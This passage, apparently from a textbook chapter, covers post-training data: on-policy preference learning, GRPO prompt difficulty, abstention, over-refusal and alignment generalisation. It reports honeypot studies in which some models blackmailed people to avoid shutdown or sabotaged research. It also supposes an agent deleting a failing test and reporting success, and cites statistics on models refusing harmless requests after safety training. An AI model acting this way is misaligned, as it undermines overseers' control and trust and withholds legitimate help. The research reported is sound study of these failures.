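Suppose the agent writes a really good patch once in 1,000 attempts. A batch of 1,000 pairs contains 2,000 patches, so about two of them are really good. If training on that batch raises the rate to 5%, the next 1,000 pairs contain about 100, and the same number of labels provides far more information about what makes a patch good. If the first batch has only 100 pairs, however, there is an 82% chance that it contains no really good patches, so the loop may never get started.

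Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, turned this idea into a theorem in January 2026. It rests on these main assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the judge's labels follow the true preferences.
- The policy adjusts the starting model's probabilities using a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer.
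- Some setting of the weights gives the ideal policy.
- Each batch is larger than a threshold that depends on how poorly the starting policy covers the ideal one.

Let $C$ measure how poor that coverage can be, $R$ how far the ideal weights may be from the starting ones, and $\varepsilon$ the error that the developer will accept. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of comparisons needed is

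$$n_{\text{offline}}\gtrsim\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\lesssim\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Poor coverage increases the number of comparisons offline training needs for every gain in precision, because all its pairs come from the starting policy. It affects on-policy training mainly at the beginning, since each successful update moves the policy into a region with better coverage. With $C=1{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and leaving out constants, offline training needs 100,000 comparisons, while on-policy training needs about 10,000, in four rounds of 2,500.

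The theorem assumes that the labels are correct. If the judge makes systematic errors, the policy converges to the judge's flawed preferences. The theorem also assumes fixed features, which is a large simplification because real language models learn their features during training.

The lower bound applies to pairs generated by the starting policy, so it does not show that good data must come from the current model. A fixed dataset from a better source could have much better coverage. Kim and colleagues designed a sampler that draws half of each batch from a fixed distribution, computed before training and spread across the features. In theory, this removes the dependence on $C$ and needs only two rounds.

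They also compared the methods on general chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a reward model as the judge. The length-adjusted share of answers that GPT-4 Turbo preferred to a reference model's rose from 32.0% to 41.3% after three passes of offline DPO, and to 45.4% after three rounds of on-policy DPO instead.

On Reddit summaries, on-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while offline DPO levelled off or got worse after its first pass. But the offline run reused the first round's pairs for all five passes, so the on-policy run learned from five times as many distinct comparisons. A third run, with new pairs from the starting policy in each round, would have shown how much of the gain came from sampling the updated policy rather than from the extra labels.

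### The quality of the chosen answers

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of the two answers in each pair separately. For each prompt, they used a reward model to rank five answers of different quality, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations. These are the length-adjusted win rates for prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Before this training, the model scored 12.7%.

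| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Changing the chosen answer moved the score by more than 10 points, compared with less than 3 for changing the rejected answer. Better chosen answers also widen the gap between the two, but this seems to explain only a small part of the effect. When Pan and colleagues kept the chosen answers the same and changed only the gap, scores moved by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

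Khaki and colleagues found that DPO works about equally well whether the best of several answers is paired with the worst one or with a random one. Dong and colleagues had success using a separate model to refine the policy's answers, then using the refined versions as the chosen answers.

It also matters which half of the pair is on-policy. Pan and colleagues kept a fixed set of good chosen answers and had the current model write the rejected ones. This scored 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain SFT on the chosen answers. At the start of training, the DPO update is proportional to

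$$\nabla\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y^-\mid x)$$

If $y^-$ is a random sample from the model, the second term averages to zero, leaving only the SFT update. This is because the model's probabilities add up to one, so they can't all fall together. The model's own mistakes therefore add little in this set-up, even though they are on-policy.

Making 10% of the data on-policy still raised the score from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen answers were good, and from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain in either case. The data with good chosen answers scored higher with no on-policy share than the data with poor ones did at any share tested.

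These findings are compatible with the coverage theorem. In on-policy DPO, the chosen answer is the better of two answers sampled from the current model, so the chosen answers improve as the model does. A developer who already has excellent answers from a stronger model or a careful person has good chosen answers from the start. On-policy sampling matters more when the model being trained is the best available source of answers, as it is for a frontier developer. However, both lines of work measure quality with reward models and automatic judges, so neither can rule out that the "better" answers partly exploit biases in those measures.

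### When the policy narrows

Training on preferences usually makes a policy's answers less varied, which makes new comparisons less informative. Suppose an agent has two ways to fix a bug and uses one of them 90% of the time. Only 18% of random pairs of its answers then compare the two methods. If it uses that method 99% of the time, the share falls to about 2%. If a faulty reward model led the agent to settle on the worse method, the loop then collects very little evidence that could correct the reward model.

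Bai and colleagues saw this risk, so they used snapshots from different rounds and stages of training simultaneously to generate answers for crowdworkers. For *Llama 2*, Meta drew the two answers in each pair from different versions of the model and varied the randomness of the sampling. Both methods make the comparisons more useful but the data slightly less on-policy.

Measuring the KL penalty from the previous round's policy can also speed up the narrowing. Suppose the reward stays fixed and one round of ideal training turns two equally likely answers into a ratio of 3 to 1. After five rounds, the ratio is still 3 to 1 if the reference is always the original model, but it is $3^5$, or 243 to 1, if the reference is the previous round's policy.

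Kim and colleagues tested this with REBEL, a method that uses the previous policy as its reference. Its win rate rose to 43.8% in the third round, then fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrected for the accumulated change was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%. The difference is small, but it fits the calculation. The timing of the decline may also explain why moving the reference helped Ackermann and colleagues, whose main experiments stopped after two or three stages.

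## Prompts that are too easy, too hard or unanswerable

Comparing two nearly identical answers teaches a model little. Similarly, in RL with automatically checked answers, if a model's answers to a prompt are all right or all wrong, their rewards don't indicate which answers to prefer. How much a model can learn from a prompt through RL therefore depends on how often it currently succeeds at that prompt.

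### Scoring answers against each other

Developers often train reasoning models with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The current policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, a checker gives each one a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes a *group-relative advantage*:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the yamllint agent writes eight patches for a bug, and a patch scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 otherwise. If one patch passes, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If four pass, each pass gets +1 and each failure gets −1. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the bug contributes nothing to the update.

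With a success rate of $p$, the chance that a group of $N$ answers contains both successes and failures is $1-p^N-(1-p)^N$, which *CoScale-RL* (2026) uses to estimate how many samples actually contribute to training. For groups of eight:

| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 7.7% | 0.010 |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 0.048 |
| 20% or 80% | 83% | 0.160 |
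| 50% | 99.2% | 0.250 |

When a model's success rate on a prompt is 95%, all eight answers are right in 66% of groups. When it is 50%, the answers are all right or all wrong in fewer than 1% of groups.

The variance is $p(1-p)$, because a reward of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the mean of the squared rewards is $p$ and the square of the mean is $p^2$. The variance also measures how fast the model can improve. If a single parameter $\theta$ determines the success rate through the logistic function, $p=\sigma(\theta)$, then $dp/d\theta=p(1-p)$, so a small change in $\theta$ raises the success rate about five times as much at 50% as at 95%. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proved more generally that the expected gradient for an input is close to zero whenever its rewards vary little. The result also covers PPO, an older RL algorithm that doesn't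 compare answers within a group. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, restores some of the lost signal, but not when all the rewards are equal.

The useful prompts change as the model improves. If training raises the agent's success rate on a bug from 5% to 50% and then to 95%, the chance of a mixed group rises from 34% to 99% and then falls back to 34%. *PAPO* (2026) reports that during GRPO training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of groups with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% while accuracy levelled off.

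GRPO therefore concentrates on prompts of medium difficulty even if the developer doesn't select them. SFT has no such implicit filter. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), fine-tuning a vision-language model on only the hard images from ImageNet raised its accuracy on that dataset by 7.08% but lowered it by 14.07% on ImageNet-R, which has a different distribution of images. Training on medium-difficulty images avoided most of this trade-off. The paper suggests that RL's implicit filter explains part of its advantage on unfamiliar data.

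### Filtering prompts during training

*DAPO* (2025), a report by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, made the filter explicit. Its *dynamic sampling* draws extra prompts and discards every group in which all the answers are right or all are wrong, until mixed groups fill the batch. When the team added this to the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of their five changes. They added it last, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would have helped without the other four.

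The discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the update, so removing them makes it larger and less noisy while leaving its average direction essentially unchanged. However, filtering requires more sampling. At a 95% success rate, only about one in three groups of eight answers survives. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that papers on dynamic sampling usually count only updates as "steps", although there may be five times as many sampling steps. *DAPO*, however, argues that the longest answers determine most of the generation time, and reports that its model reached the same score sooner with filtering.

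Other filters also remove prompts close to the extremes. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used one to raise average scores on five mathematics benchmarks by 4.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Training with this filter outperformed plain GRPO in less than half as many updates.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) objects that dynamic sampling increases the penalty for wrong answers more than the credit for right ones. At a 5% success rate, a wrong answer in a group of eight has only a 30% chance of being grouped with a right one, so filtering out groups that are all right or all wrong makes its average penalty 3.3 times as large. A right answer is nearly always grouped with a wrong one, so its average credit barely changes. The objection is less serious than it sounds, because the advantages in every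 group add up to zero with or without filtering, so total credit and total penalty across a batch grow together.

Variance also doesn't fully predict which prompts are useful. *Beyond Variance* (2026) trained models on two prompts, one easy and one hard, with a version of GRPO that amplifies rare successes and rare failures. These models did better than models trained with GRPO on two high-variance prompts. Much depended on the algorithm, since scores consistently dropped when the easy and hard prompts were used with ordinary GRPO.

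### Training on easy or hard subsets

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, ranked GSM8K problems by how often each model solved them in five attempts, then trained the model with GRPO on a tenth of the problems. The table shows the gain in test accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Easiest tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
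| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

The easiest problems gave Qwen3-4B a mixed group in only 3.7% of training steps, compared with 34.1% for the hardest. The Llama model started out weaker and got mixed groups in 20.9% of steps even with its easiest problems, so easy data were nearly sufficient for it. The paper's title overstates the case for hard examples, since training on a random tenth of the problems came within 1 to 5 points of training on the hardest tenth for every model. Pikus and colleagues also report that Qwen3-4B improved on a much harder test only when it was trained on hard problems, but its gain from 33.3% to 40.0% amounts to one more correct answer on a 15-question test.

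*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It divided the problems in a dataset called MATH by the results of eight attempts and averaged each trained model's scores over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
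| All | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Easy | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Solved at least once in eight attempts | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Never solved in eight attempts | 31.9 | 35.5 | 19.7 |

"Hard" means different things in the two studies. Pikus and colleagues' hardest problems still produced a good number of mixed groups, whereas the problems in the bottom row of this table rarely produced any. Removing those bottom-row problems from the full dataset raised each model's score by less than a point. For the larger Qwen model, one extra correct answer on AIME accounts for about two thirds of the gain.

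Training on hard problems can also harm a model, because its rare successes may be lucky guesses. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on a single geometry problem that it sometimes got right by writing only a number, and the checker rewarded these answers. After 58 steps, the model's average answer had shrunk from 511 tokens to 46, and its score on 500 MATH test problems had fallen from 65.0% to 48.4%.

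If the successes are genuine, sampling more answers makes them easier to find. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) trained models with groups of 4, 8 and 16 answers. On hard problems, larger groups raised the chance that a trained model would get a test problem right at least once in 256 attempts, but on easy problems they lowered it, apparently because the model relied more on a few familiar solutions.

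### When a problem only looks impossible

A problem that a model solves 5% of the time has a 66% chance of going unsolved in eight attempts, so a developer can easily mistake it for an impossible one. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) used 8 to 16 attempts per prompt to pick out hard prompts, and two selections for the same model overlapped by only 63% to 73%. They estimate that 90% agreement would take 242 attempts per prompt.

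Earlier researchers had called some prompts "unlearnable" because the model occasionally solved them but hardly improved. When these prompts were re-examined, the model did improve on them, at about a third of the rate for "learnable" prompts. Another 218 prompts had been excluded because the model never earned a reward on them in training, yet it solved 116 of them at least once in 128 later attempts.

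*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) explains the discovery of rare behaviours by counting the groups that contain at least one success. Repeating the same problem helps because each repetition is another chance to get a success. The models in these experiments had at most 85 million parameters, but the argument doesn't depend on model size.

RL seems to make few problems solvable that the model couldn't solve before. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RL models with the models they started from. On each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems, at most 2.1 percentage points of the gain came from problems that the original model had failed in all eight attempts, after subtracting problems that only the original model solved. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or from getting the right answer more reliably.

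### Learning hard tasks from easier ones

Training on easier problems can help a model learn to solve harder ones. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), small models couldn't learn the hardest version of a reasoning task when they trained only on that version. They could learn it when the training data included simpler examples, even if the data left out the hardest version. Very simple examples alone weren't enough. *OMEGA* (2025) found a similar limit in mathematics. RL on problems at the two lowest levels of complexity improved performance on the third level, but the gains flattened out at higher levels.

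Easy data can also be the better choice if the answers to hard problems are unreliable or expensive. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that training on easy data recovered 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard data gave on hard tests. The benefit could start to fall when the gap in difficulty between the training and test data was large enough.

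It is uncertain how far these findings extend. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that models trained on harder problems did best on a test with equal numbers of problems from five difficulty levels, while models trained on easier problems failed to generalise to harder ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ranked examples in six datasets using results from thousands of language models, and found that neither easy nor hard training data gave consistent gains across the full range of difficulty. A mixture of difficulties is the safer default. On questions about tables, *Table-r1* (2025) got 76.5% accuracy with a random mixture and 75.5% with only easy and medium examples.

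### Questions that have no answer

Some prompts have no right answer however capable the model is. A user might complain that yamllint "checks the wrong files" without attaching the configuration, and a good agent would ask for it. But if every training task has a patch that passes the tests, RL teaches the agent to guess, because guessing sometimes scores 1 and asking always scores 0.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* by training four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems. After training, it declined to answer 8%, and the other three models declined to answer 1% or less.

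They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini wrote by, for example, deleting a necessary fact. On these problems only "I don't know" earned a reward. Each cell compares ordinary RL with RL on the mixture:

| Model | Declines unanswerable word problems | Declines unanswerable factual questions | GSM8K accuracy | AMC 2023 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
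| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The smallest model learned to decline unanswerable problems only when they made up 30% of the data. It may have written "I don't know" so rarely on mathematics problems that a 10% share produced too few rewarded examples.

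The loss of accuracy is partly a consequence of the reward. Suppose a share $u$ of the problems is unanswerable and the model can't tell which. Guessing earns $(1-u)p$ on average and declining earns $u$, so declining pays better whenever

$$p<\frac{u}{1-u}$$

With $u=0.1$, such a model should give up on any problem it would solve less than 11% of the time, and with $u=0.5$ it should never answer. Real models can partly tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, but Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45% when half the training problems were unanswerable.

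All five of Shi and colleagues' tests with answerable questions are in mathematics, so the results for factual questions need more caution. A model that declines 99% of unanswerable factual questions might also decline many that it could answer.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) also found that models trained for reasoning were worse at declining to answer than the instruction-tuned models they came from, even in mathematics and science. They often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. Training on questions with missing information needn't make a model worse at difficult mathematics. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), the share of hard problems that a model solved at least once in eight attempts rose slightly after such training, from 86.44% to 86.89% for one model and from 76.67% to 77.78% for another.

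An answer of "I don't know" is also not very useful to a user who forgot to attach a file. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) therefore rewards a model for correctly explaining what information is missing. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) gives the highest reward for asking, a lower one for an answer that states its assumptions, and the lowest for only abstaining.

### Refusing harmless requests

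Training only on harmful requests creates the opposite problem, because refusing is always safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training Qwen3-4B with RL on harmful prompts and rewarding it whenever a safety classifier judged its response safe. With the model's reasoning mode off, its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test contained 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so if the rate covers both, the model must have refused at least 64% of the harmless ones.

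A second reward also scored helpfulness and penalised refusals. With the same harmful training prompts, the refusal rate fell to 5.3%, while a separate classifier classified 98.1% of responses as safe, up from 64.7% before training. A better reward can therefore partly compensate for a one-sided prompt set.

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model only on harmful requests. Its answers became much shorter and it began refusing harmless requests. They then trained on mixtures with 10% to 90% harmful prompts and rewarded helpful answers to the harmless ones. A higher share of harmful prompts made the model more resistant to attacks but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Adding harmless prompts that sounded dangerous reduced refusals without making the model less safe.

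The choice of harmless prompts can matter more than their number. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes needless refusals to the way learning to refuse one prompt makes a model more likely to refuse others it represents similarly. After safety training, the paper's models refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) took phrases from its harmful training data and wrote 248 harmless prompts around them. Training on these reduced needless refusals more than training on about 22,000 general instructions. For a coding agent, such prompts might include ordinary database questions with words like "inject", "drop" and "execute".

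Developers now build this balance into their training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety RL on harmless, harmful and borderline tasks, with a judge that scores responses to all of them. The trade-off remains, though. In an early version, switching from a 100-billion-parameter safety teacher to a 501-billion-parameter one reduced needless refusals by 48.7%, but the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%.

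## Alignment training on prompts unlike those met in use

A safety dataset can balance harmful and harmless requests well and still look nothing like the situations in which a model later acts. Suppose the yamllint agent's developers teach it honesty through ordinary chats in which it declines to help users write misleading emails. In use, the agent has a terminal and a failing test, and it could delete the test and report success. Nobody has asked it for anything dishonest, and no training prompt resembled this situation, so its behaviour depends on how far the training generalises.

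### Safety chats without tools

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies worked as agents in fictional organisations. In one test, the model learns from emails that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, resorted to blackmail. Researchers call such a scenario a *honeypot* because it offers the model a tempting chance to misbehave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause and tried to correct the behaviour.

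They considered three explanations. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded the wrong behaviour, training for other skills might have generalised badly, or the safety training might have had a gap. In the last case, the model would have fallen back on what it learned about AI in pretraining, much of it from science fiction. They now think the gap was largely responsible, because the vast majority of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary chats in which the model didn't use tools as an agent.

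The evidence for this is mostly indirect. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, which suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the Claude character. Better safety data reduced misconduct, but it could have done so whatever the cause. Misconduct also fell during further RL, which the team takes as evidence against the other two explanations. However, that RL used only environments meant to teach harmlessness, so it couldn't show whether training on coding or mathematics had caused the misconduct.

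In a more direct experiment, the team took RL environments in which a user makes a harmful request and added more elaborate system prompts and definitions of tools that were of no use for the request. They left the user's message unchanged. Training on a mix of these altered chats and the plain ones made the model improve faster on the honeypots. The team calls the effect substantial in the post's introduction and "small but significant" in the results section.

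Tool definitions are part of the state, so they could plausibly affect a model's behavior even when it doesn't need the tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a model with tools committed violations on prompts it had refused in a text-only chat, sometimes while stating a refusal. But Kutasov and colleagues changed the tools and the system prompts together. Some of the new system prompts described circumstances in which helping might be acceptable, which probably made the requests harder to judge. The gain could therefore come from more varied prompts, harder prompts, or prompts that looked more like the test.

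### Training on scenarios close to the test

Training on honeypots reduced misconduct but did not eliminate it, so the mismatch in prompts was not the whole problem. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar in structure to the test honeypots and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. SFT on these transcripts lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct on three honeypots only from 22% to 15%.

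They then generated new answers with an instruction added to the system prompt, such as one to act openly and leave final decisions to humans, and removed the instruction before training. The model had also behaved well in the earlier transcripts, but in the new ones it more often discussed the ethics of its situation instead of ignoring the chance to misbehave. Training on answers generated with the best instruction reduced misconduct to about 3%, and using about three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

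In the most surprising dataset, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. In one chat, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act more often without human approval, and Claude explains what to settle before loosening the rule. The dataset contains no honeypots, and the model has no tools and nothing of its own at stake. Training on three million tokens of these chats worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of honeypots.

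To make this dataset, Claude wrote scenarios based on sections of its *constitution*, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. It revised the prompts, then answered them under an added instruction to follow the constitution. Finally, it reviewed each conversation against the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section better. The team also tried leaving out some of these steps.

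| Training prompts | Answers | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | | 22% |
| Honeypots | Filtered for good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots | Written under the best added instruction | About 29 million | About 3% |
| Honeypots | Same method | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Requests for advice | Written under an instruction, then rewritten | 3 million | About 1% |
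| Requests for advice, prompts not revised | Same method | Not stated | 2% |
| Requests for advice | Written under an instruction, not rewritten | Not stated | 19% |

Answer quality had the largest effect. Better answers to honeypot prompts lowered misconduct from 15% to 3% with about the same amount of data. Rewriting the answers to requests for advice lowered it from 19% to 1%. The variety of the advice prompts can't explain the second drop, because the version with 19% misconduct drew on the same range of scenarios.

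However, the table suggests that similar prompts help when the answers are only fairly good, and that excellent answers can make up for distant prompts. The 3% and 19% results both came from answers written under an added instruction without a final rewrite, and the honeypot prompts did far better. The comparison is rough because the instructions differed and the honeypot dataset was probably much larger.

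These results also bear on the advice to train on what a model does. The model's own filtered honeypot answers helped much less than honeypot answers it wrote under an added instruction. If Claude already behaved well in about four out of five training scenarios, as it did on the test, filtering left mostly text it would have written anyway, and training on a model's own typical text changes it little. The answers that helped more were off-policy because Claude wrote them under a different prompt. Claude still wrote them itself, which may have limited the damage to its other abilities, as it did when researchers trained models on their own pirate talk.

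Training on prompts close to the test also makes the test a poor guide to behaviour in other situations. On a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice did better overall than models trained on either the small or the large honeypot dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose production training included honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations very different from those honeypots it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on them. The two production models differ in many other ways, so the experimental comparison is better evidence.

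### How explanations affect generalisation

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models generalise better when they learn why an action is right. The rewriting step alone can't establish this, because a rewrite can change the advice, tone and level of detail as well as the reasons.

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the idea on a harmless habit. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics solutions with boxed final answers, then measured how often it boxed its answers to other kinds of question. After training on these examples alone, it did so 10.3% of the time. When each training example also included a first-person statement that the model always puts its final answer in a box, the rate was 94.5%.

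However, a neutral sentence about the question belonging to a larger set of problems raised the rate to 62.5%, which the researchers cannot explain. The model may have learned to write the sentence before every answer, so that its prefixes on new topics resembled those in training. Other filler sentences gave rates as low as 21.5%. The stated reason clearly helped, but much of the effect may not depend on its meaning.

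In a richer test, they trained a model to show concern for animals. Training on answers that gave animal suffering as a reason generalised better than training on answers that made the same practical recommendations for other reasons. The model picked up the trait more strongly when GPT-4.1 rewrote the training answers than when the model rewrote them itself, but it also lost more accuracy on science questions. In a larger model, mixing in its own answers to unrelated prompts prevented most of a similar loss.

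The clearest evidence comes from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), which trained two copies of a model on different documents before fine-tuning. Both sets of documents explained the same preferences about cheese, one by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. The team then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats about cheese. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

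The chats used the same prompts and answers, so only the documents can explain the difference. As with the regression trained without the strange input, each copy's solution depended on where it started.

Li, Wichers and colleagues applied the method to agents that discover they may be replaced. The training chats were single exchanges without tools, and the documents explained why an AI shouldn't protect itself at others' expense. Training on both reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the chats alone came close to these results. In one of the models, however, training on much more chat data that included the model's reasoning worked nearly as well as the combination.

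The team also compared bare rules with two longer versions, one that explained the rules and one that added detailed subrules. Both longer versions reduced misconduct. Explanations worked better than subrules against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. In one model, this happened in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

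### Documents that had little effect

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. The researchers trained three versions of a model similar to o4-mini. One was trained on about 340 million tokens of documents in which fictional AIs behave well, another on a similar amount about AIs that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning and coding training.

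The documents had less influence on test results as the tests became less like them. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked as expected. On chat tests, the two models trained on documents mostly scored about the same, and at least as well as the third. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic had more success with documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which together reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The difference may be due to content, since OpenAI's documents described choices in particular scenarios, while Anthropic's discussed principles and character at length. Another possible reason is that OpenAI left out safety training to measure the effect of the documents alone. Li, Wichers and colleagues found that documents need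 demonstrations to work well. Blackmail was also one of the few tests on which OpenAI's good documents helped, so success on it may be weak evidence of success on other agentic tasks.

### Health conversations and coding tests

Training on distant prompts can also work with RL. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a standard RL mixture at OpenAI with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. A language model generated these deliberately difficult conversations, each with its own grading criteria. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across 53 separate evaluations. It improved on 44 of them and was significantly worse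 on three.

A stricter experiment used only conversations about health and tested the model on other subjects. The model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations. On coding tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, though none of the added data concerned code. Health scores also improved when the training data left out all health and science conversations, so transfer worked in both directions.

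The agreement with Anthropic's results is encouraging, because the companies used different training methods and different tests, but neither experiment shows that matching prompts would have been worse. Jagadeesh and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on coding prompts with equally careful grading, and prompts that teach the right behaviour in code directly could still improve a lot on the score of 0.400.

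### Narrow training and emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can also make it behave badly in other, more serious ways, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4o learned to write insecure code without warning the user. Afterwards, it sometimes gave dangerous medical advice or praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) builds on this experiment.

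Emergent misalignment varies a lot between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code to separate emergent misalignment from the general damage fine-tuning can do. Only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it consistently.

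Training on bad advice seems to cause broad misalignment more easily than training on bad code. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a model with only 7 billion parameters gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, compared with less than 5% before. Even good data can do some harm. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The highest-voted answers caused some misalignment, and the lowest-voted ones caused more. Part of the effect may therefore come from forgetting earlier safety training.

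Stopping training early also helps limit misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models every five steps and looked for the last version without a significant rise in misalignment. On average, that version had learned 93% of the coding task. But this result covers only one set of prompts. Under adversarial prompts, an early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

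### Distance from the training prompts

In August 2026, Li, Dai and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, showed that it is possible to predict where the bad behaviour will appear. They ran the *original* model on each prompt and recorded its *activations*, the numbers that a network computes internally as it reads. If $h(x)$ is the list of activations at the last token of prompt $x$, and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the training prompts, the distance of a new prompt from the training data is

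$$d(x)=1-\cos\big(h(x),\mu\big),\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h(x_i)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a prompt that the model represents much like the average training prompt has a distance near zero.

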